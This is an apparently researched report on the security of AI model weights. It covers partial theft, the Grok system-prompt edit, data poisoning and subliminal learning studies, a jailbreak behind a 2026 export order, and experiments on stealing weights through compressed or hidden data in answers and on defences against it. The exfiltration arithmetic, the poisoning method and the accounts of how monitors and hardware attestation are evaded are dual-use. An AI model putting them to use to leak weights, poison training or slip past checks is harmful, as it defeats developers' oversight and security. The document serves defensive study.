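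A large model is usually stored as many files. A model with a trillion weights might be split into 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, so a thief who gets 390 of them has 97.5 per cent of the weights. The model runs its calculations through a series of layers. If it has 80 layers and the files store them in order, the ten missing files contain only about two layers. The thief might recover most of the model's ability by skipping those layers, or by adding new ones and training only them. Repair is harder if each file contains a slice of every layer, because the missing files then leave gaps in all 80. A thief with only a few files gets very little in either case.

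The gap matters much less if the model is a retrained version of a public one. Retraining usually changes most of the weights only slightly, so the thief can fill the gap with the corresponding parts of the public model. The resulting model lacks some of the customer's improvements but probably still works.

An unfinished checkpoint has all its parts, but its training has not ended. How much it is worth depends on when the owner saved it. Gains from pretraining shrink as the run goes on. Suppose the loss is proportional to the computation used, raised to the power −0.05, so that each doubling lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent. Then a checkpoint saved after 90 per cent of the computation has a loss of

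0.9<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 1.005

times the final one, or half a per cent higher. To finish a run that costs $140 million, the thief would need about $14 million of computing, plus suitable data. Checkpoints often include the records that the training program needs to resume, which would make this easier. A pretraining checkpoint would still need post-training, which is usually the larger obstacle.

Low-rank adaptation, the cheap method that hobbyists used on LLaMA, produces a small add-on to an existing model. A stolen add-on is nearly useless if the underlying model is private. But if that model is public, the thief can download it and combine the two to get the customer's complete model, even though the stolen file is a tiny fraction of its size.

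All of these could plausibly have been on Fireworks' machines. PulseAugur lists both full retraining and low-rank adaptation among Fireworks' services. "Incomplete" fits missing files or an unfinished checkpoint well, but would be an odd word for a finished add-on. 杨 calls the weights "unfinished" in Chinese, which suggests a checkpoint but may just be a translation of "incomplete". The same article describes the stolen datasets as fragments, and an intruder who copied only parts of datasets may have copied only parts of models too. This slightly favours missing files, but the evidence is inconclusive.

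The models were probably not frontier models. Fireworks mainly sells access to open-weight models, so the weights it holds for customers are probably retrained versions of those. Uber, Notion and Cursor report losing data or credentials, but none reports losing weights. A thief who took a retrained public model would gain the customer's specialised improvements, which could matter to a direct competitor, but little general ability beyond what anyone can already download for free.

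The same breach would do much more damage if a developer had given the provider a finished, unreleased frontier model to prepare for its launch. The provider needs the complete weights to run the model, so the developer would depend on the provider to protect them while they are in use.

The answers to the five questions differ between the weights and the keys.

| Question | Incomplete weights | Customers' keys |
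|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder reach? | Part of some models, or unfinished versions of them, in a few accounts | Keys and tokens that opened storage and other services |
| How long did the access last? | Not public | Uber dates the access to its data to 7 October; Cursor last saw its attacker on 1 November |
| Could the owner end it, and what did the intruder keep? | No; any copies remain usable | Yes, by cancelling the keys, but the intruder keeps the files they opened |
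| Which safeguards still applied? | Only those trained into the weights, which the holder can remove | The usual filters, if the key opened a model's endpoint |
| How much lead time was lost? | Probably little in general ability; possibly some for individual customers | None directly, unless a key led to an unreleased model or its training data |

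## A model altered and a model withdrawn: Grok in May 2025, Anthropic's models in June 2026

A developer and its users can lose a great deal when someone changes how a model behaves or makes it unavailable, even if nobody copies anything. In May 2025, an edit to a short text changed what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told people on the social network X. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

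### One edit to Grok's instructions

X users can question Grok by tagging its account in a post. On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to dozens of posts, even when the posts were about something else (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. In a statement quoted by Neowin, the company said the change was made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

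One edit could reach every user because the serving software puts the same system prompt before each user's question, and every token of the answer depends on both. Changing the prompt can therefore shift every answer from the next request onwards, without retraining the model or updating an app. The weights don't change, so restoring the old prompt restores the old behaviour.

Users noticed the problem because the answers had nothing to do with their questions, and xAI fixed it within a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. The company then said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and have a team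 on duty at all hours to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The extra checks matter most, because whoever made the edit bypassed the existing review. Publishing the prompt helps less, since someone who can bypass a review could change the prompt on the server without changing the GitHub copy.

xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they had been able to make the change. "Unauthorised" is also the company's own description, and outsiders can't check it. Musk himself had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, and this was the second such explanation in three months. In February, xAI had blamed an unauthorised edit when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

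Once users know that someone has altered a model, they have reason to doubt its other answers. Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll that month, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was the cause.

The Grok edit was easy to spot because it was clumsy. If someone had told a programming model to leave a security hole in one program out of a hundred, users would have had little to notice. An unreleased model also has far fewer users to notice a change.

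### Tampering that stays in the weights

An intruder who changes a model's weights or training data can do more lasting damage. The change passes into every later copy of the model, including versions that customers retrain for themselves, and the owner can't remove it by restoring a text file.

Surprisingly little bad data can alter a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

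The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. At four characters per token, that is 1.7 megabytes of text. A thief copying a model with a trillion weights has to move about a million times as much data out of the owner's systems. Someone who could write to the training data for a few seconds could therefore do lasting harm without setting off an alarm for large outgoing transfers.

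The experiment is limited because producing gibberish is a simple habit to teach and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Companies also train frontier models much further after pretraining, which might remove the habit.

Tampering can outlast the altered model if its owner uses that model to write training material. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a small OpenAI model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The lists never mentioned owls, so a person reading them would have found nothing to remove. Yet when asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before that training.

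This worked only when both models started from the same or very similar weights. A successor pretrained from scratch is therefore probably safe from this effect, but a new version built on the old weights may not be.

If the owner discovers the tampering, it can go back to a checkpoint saved before the intrusion. Suppose an intruder poisons the data 30 per cent of the way through a run that costs $140 million, and the owner finds out at the end. Repeating the remaining 70 per cent costs $98 million. If the owner can't tell when the intrusion began, it may have to start again and pay the full $140 million. The delay may do more harm than the expense, because three months of retraining would use up most of a lead that averages four months.

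If the owner finds a change to the model before release, no customer has relied on the altered version. But an intruder who gets in during training can affect everything that comes afterwards, and only the owner's staff and a few partners can notice.

### When the developer itself is the suspected tamperer

A developer can alter its own model more easily than any intruder can. In 2026 the Pentagon treated this as a reason to stop buying from Anthropic.

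The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic allowed most military uses of Claude but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

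The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces how the government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who had assessed the risk, declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger in new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning".

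They had little choice, because Anthropic had shown, and no one had disputed, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military had installed it. An installed model doesn't change, so to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

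The D.C. Circuit, applying a broader law, ruled the other way on 25 September by two votes to one. In the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, and that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

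The judges also drew different conclusions from Claude's record. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted. Lin examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. She found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved them.

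Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and she warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar case on 13 October when it asked the full court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). At the May hearing, its lawyer had argued that a government that dislikes a model can simply choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

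The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority was right that whoever trains a model has great power over the people who use it. Lin faulted the government for never explaining why its own tests would fail to catch a hidden change, and the poisoning experiment suggests an explanation. If the trigger is ten random letters, there are 26<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possibilities, and a tester who tries a billion of them has about a 1 in 140,000 chance of finding the right one. Testers have better methods than guessing, but ordinary questions would probably not reveal such a change.

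However, this applies to every developer, so it can't show that Anthropic is a worse risk than its competitors. The government relied on distrust to make that case, and Lin's criticism of its evidence is convincing. The majority's reasoning is more useful for thinking about breaches, because an intruder who can change a model during training has the same power as the developer but doesn't have the developer's reputation to protect.

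### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the first export control aimed at specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

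Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Presumably Anthropic could not quickly tell which customers were Americans. An email address or payment card does not show nationality, and a business customer may have employees from many countries. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

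Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter had not explained the government's security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

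Anthropic conceded that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to carry out, and to catch them by monitoring. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked the model's hacking skills in general. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model.

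The government called it a matter of trust. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic's account is much more detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Its central claim is plausible, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and programmers ask models to do this every day. That also makes the request hard to block, since a filter that stops it would also stop much of the defensive work the model is good for. The government may have worried less about the flaws in the demonstration than about what the same request would find in more important software, and Anthropic's statement does not rule this out.

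The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) attributes the decision to a review of the security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The models had been unavailable for about 19 of their first 22 days.

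### Who lost what in June

It is much clearer who lost access than how the loss affected them. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably includes everyone who could have chosen it. Few of them can have come to depend on it within three days. Mythos 5's users had more at stake, because they were using it to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic's foreign employees could also no longer use the company's strongest public model in their own work.

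Some consequences continued after access returned. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of a model's users.

Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, apparently because of the supply-chain dispute. The source for this is a headline from Nextgov, a government technology outlet, that appears beside Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Without better evidence, the agency's loss should not be counted as an effect of the export order.

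The supply-chain dispute had already produced a larger withdrawal. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin's order lists how agencies responded. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, said it would suspend Anthropic's models immediately, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been more useful before Trump's order than three days after it.

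| Who lost the model | How long they had used it | Time allowed for the change | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies, from 27 February 2026 | Varied | Hours to days in several agencies | Other companies' models |
| The Department of War | Since 2024 | Up to 180 days | Other companies' models |
| Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June 2026 | Three days | None | Anthropic's other models |

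The 180 days are good evidence that the department depended on Claude. It had called Claude an unacceptable threat to national security, yet planned to keep using it for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Slow procurement may explain some of the delay, but the department evidently thought that losing Claude overnight would be worse than using it a while longer.

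Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the government had told the appeals court that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off service at any time. This argument did not fit the military's installed copies well, because Anthropic can't reach them. It did apply to customers who use an endpoint, whose service was shut down three weeks later, although the government prompted that shutdown.

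### Measuring dependency

The number of users says little about how much an outage costs. It depends on how good the replacement is and how quickly people can switch to it. Suppose that a team does work worth *v* a day with its usual model and *a* a day with the best replacement. It needs *d* days to get the replacement running, during which it can do none of this work, and spends *c* on the change. An outage that lasts *T* days, where *T* is at least *d*, then costs

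*L* = *d* × *v* + (*T* − *d*) × (*v* − *a*) + *c*.

If the replacement during the 19-day outage in June is 90 per cent as good as the withdrawn model, *v* is 100 and *a* is 90. A team that adopted the new model three days before the outage still has its old model set up, so *d* and *c* are zero. The team loses 19 × 10 = 190, or about two days' work.

A team that has built its product around a model for a year might need ten days to move to another supplier and five days' worth of work for rewriting and testing. It would then lose 1,000 + 90 + 500 = 1,590, or about 16 days' work. This is eight times as much as the other team loses from the same outage, even though the replacement is just as good.

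By this measure the June suspension was fairly mild, because the models were new and Anthropic's older ones kept running. A government order or an attack that shut down all of a company's models would cost far more, since all its customers would have to find another supplier at the same time.

The calculation changes if no other model can do the work. A security team might use Mythos 5 to find flaws that older models miss. For that work, *a* is zero, and the team loses all 19 days no matter how recently it started using the model. The loss of an unreleased model can therefore be serious even if the developer shares it with only a few partners.

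A breach could lead to the same kind of shutdown. In June, the government acted on doubts about Fable 5's safeguards that, as far as Anthropic could tell, came from a single narrow jailbreak. Evidence that a foreign state had reached an unreleased model would give officials a stronger reason to act. The owner might also shut down the endpoint while it looked for the intruder.

If the intruder has already copied the weights, however, a shutdown takes the model away only from the owner's partners. Defenders would be without the model for part of the time when they needed it most.

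## Experiments on moving weights out of a data centre, and on preventing it

An intruder who reaches the machines that hold a model still has to get the weights out, and the file is very large. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much protection the file's size gives and have tried to increase that protection.

### Size as protection

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model are 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits (10<sup>8</sup> bits) a second, the copy takes

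1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours. If the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, it takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. A security team that looks into an odd transfer the next morning could stop the slower copy but would be too late for the faster one.

At 10 gigabits a second, even the uncompressed file can be copied out in 27 minutes, so size protects a model only if the owner keeps the transfer rate low. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started to do this, with "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on the rate of outgoing data) around the systems that hold its weights. It gave no figures, but it hopes to make the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network.

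A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works even against methods of theft that nobody foresaw. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes.

But the limit on outgoing data can't be zero for a model that answers users. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that is 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the whole model. If the limit were just high enough for these users, a thief who could use all of it could take the weights out in 16 hours.

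The owner can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. A language model can predict most of a text, so a machine that runs the same model needs only a few bits per token to reconstruct it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed real chats to about 1.7 bits per token, while plain text takes roughly 32. At that rate, the 3 terabytes a day shrink to about 160 gigabytes, and moving 2 terabytes of weights out would take nearly 13 days. But the method is fragile because the two machines must compute the same probabilities, and a small numerical difference can garble the rest of the message.

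The same researchers also tried sending only ten bits. Claude Haiku, a weak model, attempted a problem and then asked Claude Opus, a stronger one, ten yes/no questions about its attempt. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku then solved 7 to 72 per cent, depending on the test. But when Haiku answered its own questions, its results were within six percentage points of these on seven of the eight tests, and sometimes better. Opus was also given the correct answer before it replied. Most of the gain evidently came from giving Haiku a second look, so a company could not yet sell a frontier model's abilities through such a narrow channel.

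### How far a thief could shrink the file

Companies compress their own models too, but usually no more than fourfold, because the compressed model has to run at full speed. A thief can accept much more damage from compression, unpack the file slowly and repair the model with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress a model, using two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

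| Model | Bits kept per weight, out of 16 | Compression | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

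The smaller model kept nearly all of its score at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used for pretraining. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the ability had survived in the compressed file.

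The larger model did much worse, losing about half of its score above chance at elevenfold compression. It also got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the shorter training caused the loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight Llama model might remain usable after 160-fold compression, but they base this on how closely the unpacked weights match the originals and did not test what the unpacked model could do. A multiple-choice exam is also an easy test for a compressed model to pass. Someone who steals a model for its hacking skills needs it to carry out long tasks, where small errors add up.

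Sixteenfold compression also saves less time if the owner already serves the model in compressed form. At four bits per weight, a trillion-weight model takes 11 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. Compressing it further to one bit per weight would make copying only four times faster.

### How compression changes the odds of a theft

Brown and colleagues also built a simple model of a theft through the endpoint. The intruder already controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in the answers to accounts that an accomplice controls. The theft takes

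*T* = *M* × *c* ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

days, where *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* the fraction left after compression. *E* is the amount of data each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts, and *s* the share of that data that can carry hidden content. If the owner has a chance *p* of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

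The results below are based on assumed values: a model of 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of a tenth and a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. The last two columns also include compression of 32 times.

| What each account receives per day | Time, uncompressed | Chance of success | Time, compressed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
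| The same and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Nearly 100% |

The chances of success depend heavily on the owner's daily chance of noticing the theft, and the 0.1 per cent used here is a guess. At 1 per cent, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15 per cent of the time instead of 83. The calculation also assumes a busy intruder is no easier to notice than a quiet one, and it leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the owner's machines. The assumed 32-fold compression is higher than any in the experiments. At 28-fold, the small model had already lost about a quarter of its score above chance.

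Sending out one image a day makes the theft 51 times faster, a bigger speedup than compression gives. An owner could therefore slow a theft considerably by keeping the weights on machines that send out only text and producing images and speech elsewhere, as Brown and colleagues recommend.

They tested three ways of protecting the weights themselves. One was to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress. This raised the compressed size by 3 to 10 per cent, which would add at most 17 minutes to the 2 hours and 47 minutes needed to copy the weights.

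Another defence was to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. If one table of weights is doubled and the next one halved, their product stays the same, and more complicated changes can also preserve it. A thief who copies the model slowly would then collect pieces that don't fit together. But the thief can use the unchanged product to bring the pieces back into a common form. The researchers did this easily for one layer of a small model, though recovering all the layers at once proved much harder. They concluded that the defence is not enough by itself.

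The third measure was a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records the time and the server. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. They consider it the most attractive of the three because it adds little overhead. But it can't stop a theft, and it helps afterwards only if the owner sees the stolen copy, as Mistral did with Miqu, whereas a state could keep the weights to itself.

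### Checking answers by computing them again

The owner can also look for the hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that works even if the intruder controls the server that produces the answers.

A language model generates each token using its list of probabilities and a random number. Computers derive these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the company records the seed, a separate machine with the same weights can compute which token an uncompromised server would have generated.

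Suppose the next word is "big" with probability 0.6, "large" with 0.3 and "huge" with 0.1. A random number below 0.6 selects "big", and the recorded seed gives 0.45. If the answer contains "large" instead, the server did not follow this rule, and an intruder may have used the choice of word to send data.

This test is not exact, because the two machines don't always compute the same probabilities. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on things like how many requests the chip is handling at once. One machine may get 0.600 for "big" and the other 0.599. If the random number is 0.5995, the machines will choose different words even if neither has been tampered with. The checker has to accept both words, so an intruder can choose either one at that point.

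Points where the same request can lead to different continuations are fairly rare. The researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same request 1,000 times with the same seed, and at about 95 per cent of the points in its answers there was only one continuation. For a small Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 99.8 per cent. Their checker estimates how likely an honest server with small rounding errors would be to choose each token, and flags implausible tokens.

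Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because a machine can process a finished text in one pass instead of token by token. The owner also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1 per cent of all answers hide data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does.

On the largest model tested, with 30 billion weights, an intruder who avoided triggering flags could send at most 0.5 per cent of the data that the tokens could otherwise carry. The researchers estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days.

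The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an intruder who can send any tokens, including gibberish that a simple filter would catch. A token can carry about 17 bits, so 0.5 per cent is 0.085 bits. The intruder in Brown and colleagues' model has to write plausible text and hides about 5 bits in each word, or 3.75 per token. The slowdown for that intruder would be about 44-fold, which would still turn 188 days into more than 22 years. The real slowdown could be larger, because 0.5 per cent is an upper bound.

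The rate of false alarms is less clear, because Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues put it below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1 per cent of honest tokens, in their abstract but give 10<sup>−2</sup> per cent, a hundredth of that, later in the paper. An honest answer of 500 tokens would contain up to five false flags on average at the higher rate, while only about one answer in 20 would contain any at the lower rate. Either way, a company could not treat a single flag as proof of an intrusion and would have to look for patterns across many answers.

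### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

A company can encrypt weights on a disk, but the chip has to decrypt them before using them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage. The hardware sets aside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that other software, including the operator's, can't read. It also signs an attestation, a statement of what the machine is running, so that the weights' owner can send the decryption key only to a machine running the expected software. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as keeping data private and computations correct on servers that the data's owner does not control.

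Jain and colleagues point out several gaps. Nvidia's version encrypts data on its way to the chip, but the weights then sit unencrypted in the chip's own memory, where only access rules protect them. The feature typically slows responses by 10 to 20 per cent, so many companies go without it. A cluster also loses its protection if even one of its machines lacks the feature.

In October 2025, researchers broke the system at a more basic level, using a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory (The Hacker News, 2025). They built it from parts costing under $1,000 and used it to extract secret keys, including attestation keys, from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. They could then run AI programs without any protection and still pass Nvidia's check that the machine was secure. They did not steal any weights, but an owner who relied on that check could send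 weights straight to a thief. Researchers had published two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, weeks earlier.

The attack requires a device inside the server, so it matters most to companies that rent machines in someone else's building. AMD confirmed the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but does not plan a fix, because it did not design the targeted feature to withstand physical attacks.

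*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access. It uses Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A program sharing a graphics chip with a language model could then read the model's weights. The researchers identified which public model the weights came from using simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the numbers in each layer. They left rebuilding a working model to future research. A frontier model fills many chips by itself, so an outsider's program would rarely share one with it.

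CloakLM, a system built by Jain and colleagues, is meant to make raw copies of a chip's memory useless. Serving software normally stores weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them. CloakLM shuffles the layers, scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, and fills the link to the chip with meaningless traffic to slow any copying through it.

The researchers needed about eight hours to rebuild 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a memory copy without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Their attack tries different orders of the copied pieces until the model gives a known correct answer, and the 32 pieces in 64 megabytes can be ordered in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup>, ways. The extra traffic also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

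The overhead was low. The researchers measured no slowdown per token, although loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte and each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. At the same rate, loading 2 terabytes would take about 37 minutes longer, or less if many machines loaded their parts at once.

A more capable thief would not try possible orders of the pieces at random. Scattering the pieces leaves their contents unchanged, and *GPUBreach* found that simple statistics can tell the layers of different models apart. Similar statistics might show which pieces belong together, but Jain and colleagues did not test such an attack. They simulated eavesdropping on the link to the chip using a small image classifier rather than a language model. They say they want to make theft harder but can't rule it out.

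The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among priorities in AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers have yet to design, came eighth.

### What an insider could still do

Each measure assumes that the intruder lacks some kind of access.

| Measure | Tested on | Who could get round it |
|---|---|---|
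| Outgoing-data limits | In use at Anthropic, without published results | Someone who carries out a disk |
| Recomputing answers | Models of up to 30 billion weights | Someone who controls the logs, the seeds or the checking machine |
| Confidential computing | Commercial servers | Someone who can attach a device to the server |
| CloakLM | Up to 30 billion weights for speed, 11 gigabytes for the attack | Someone who controls the serving software |

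Calculations about network speed do not apply to an employee who can access the weights file and carry it out on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude such a person from their model. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, which helps against a lone insider but not against two who work together. It designed these controls to stop non-state attackers, so they fall short of RAND's higher security levels.

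Encrypted backups are another weak point. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage system and then needs only the key from the main system. A typical key is 32 bytes, too small for any limit on outgoing data to stop, so the owner has to protect backups and keys as carefully as the running model.

The same researchers warn that limiting how much data each machine can send is not enough. If 10,000 servers each leak an equal share of a 2-terabyte model, each sends only 200 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds at 100 megabits a second. The owner needs a limit on the total leaving the site.

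The results may not hold for frontier models, which may have more than 30 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would help thieves. The recomputing check may also work less well at that scale. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested ordinary generation, but many companies use a small model to draft several tokens and the large one to check them. Some versions of this method accept more than one possible token, which would give an intruder more room to hide data.

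### Why delay is worth more before release

A model in a closed preview has far fewer users than a released one, so its owner can set a much lower limit on the data leaving the data centre. If 10,000 people each receive ten pages a day, only 300 megabytes need to leave daily. A thief who could use that whole allowance would need 417 days to extract a 2-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold. But if those people run programs that each receive a thousand times as much text, the limit must be a thousand times higher, and the same theft takes ten hours. The owner of a preview like Glasswing, whose partners scan huge amounts of code, therefore has to choose between a tight limit and heavy use.

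A slow theft also gives the owner time to notice. Suppose a thief starts copying a finished model six months before its release, when the owner has a ten-month lead in general ability, and the copy takes 200 days. If the owner has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, it has an 87 per cent chance of catching the thief in time and keeping the whole lead. Otherwise the thief finishes after 6.6 months and can take only the remaining 3.4 months of the lead. On average the owner keeps about 9.5 of the ten months. If the copy took a single day, the owner would keep only about four days of its lead on average.

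If the same slow theft starts on release day, the owner has only a four-month lead to protect, which ends before the copy is complete.

This calculation treats an unfinished copy as worthless, as Brown and colleagues more or less do. That is reasonable if the owner cuts off the thief on day 20, when the thief has a tenth of the file. But by day 195 the thief has 97.5 per cent of it and may be able to repair the incomplete model. To keep most of its lead, the owner has to notice the theft well before the copy is complete.

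## RAND's five security levels and what developers have committed to

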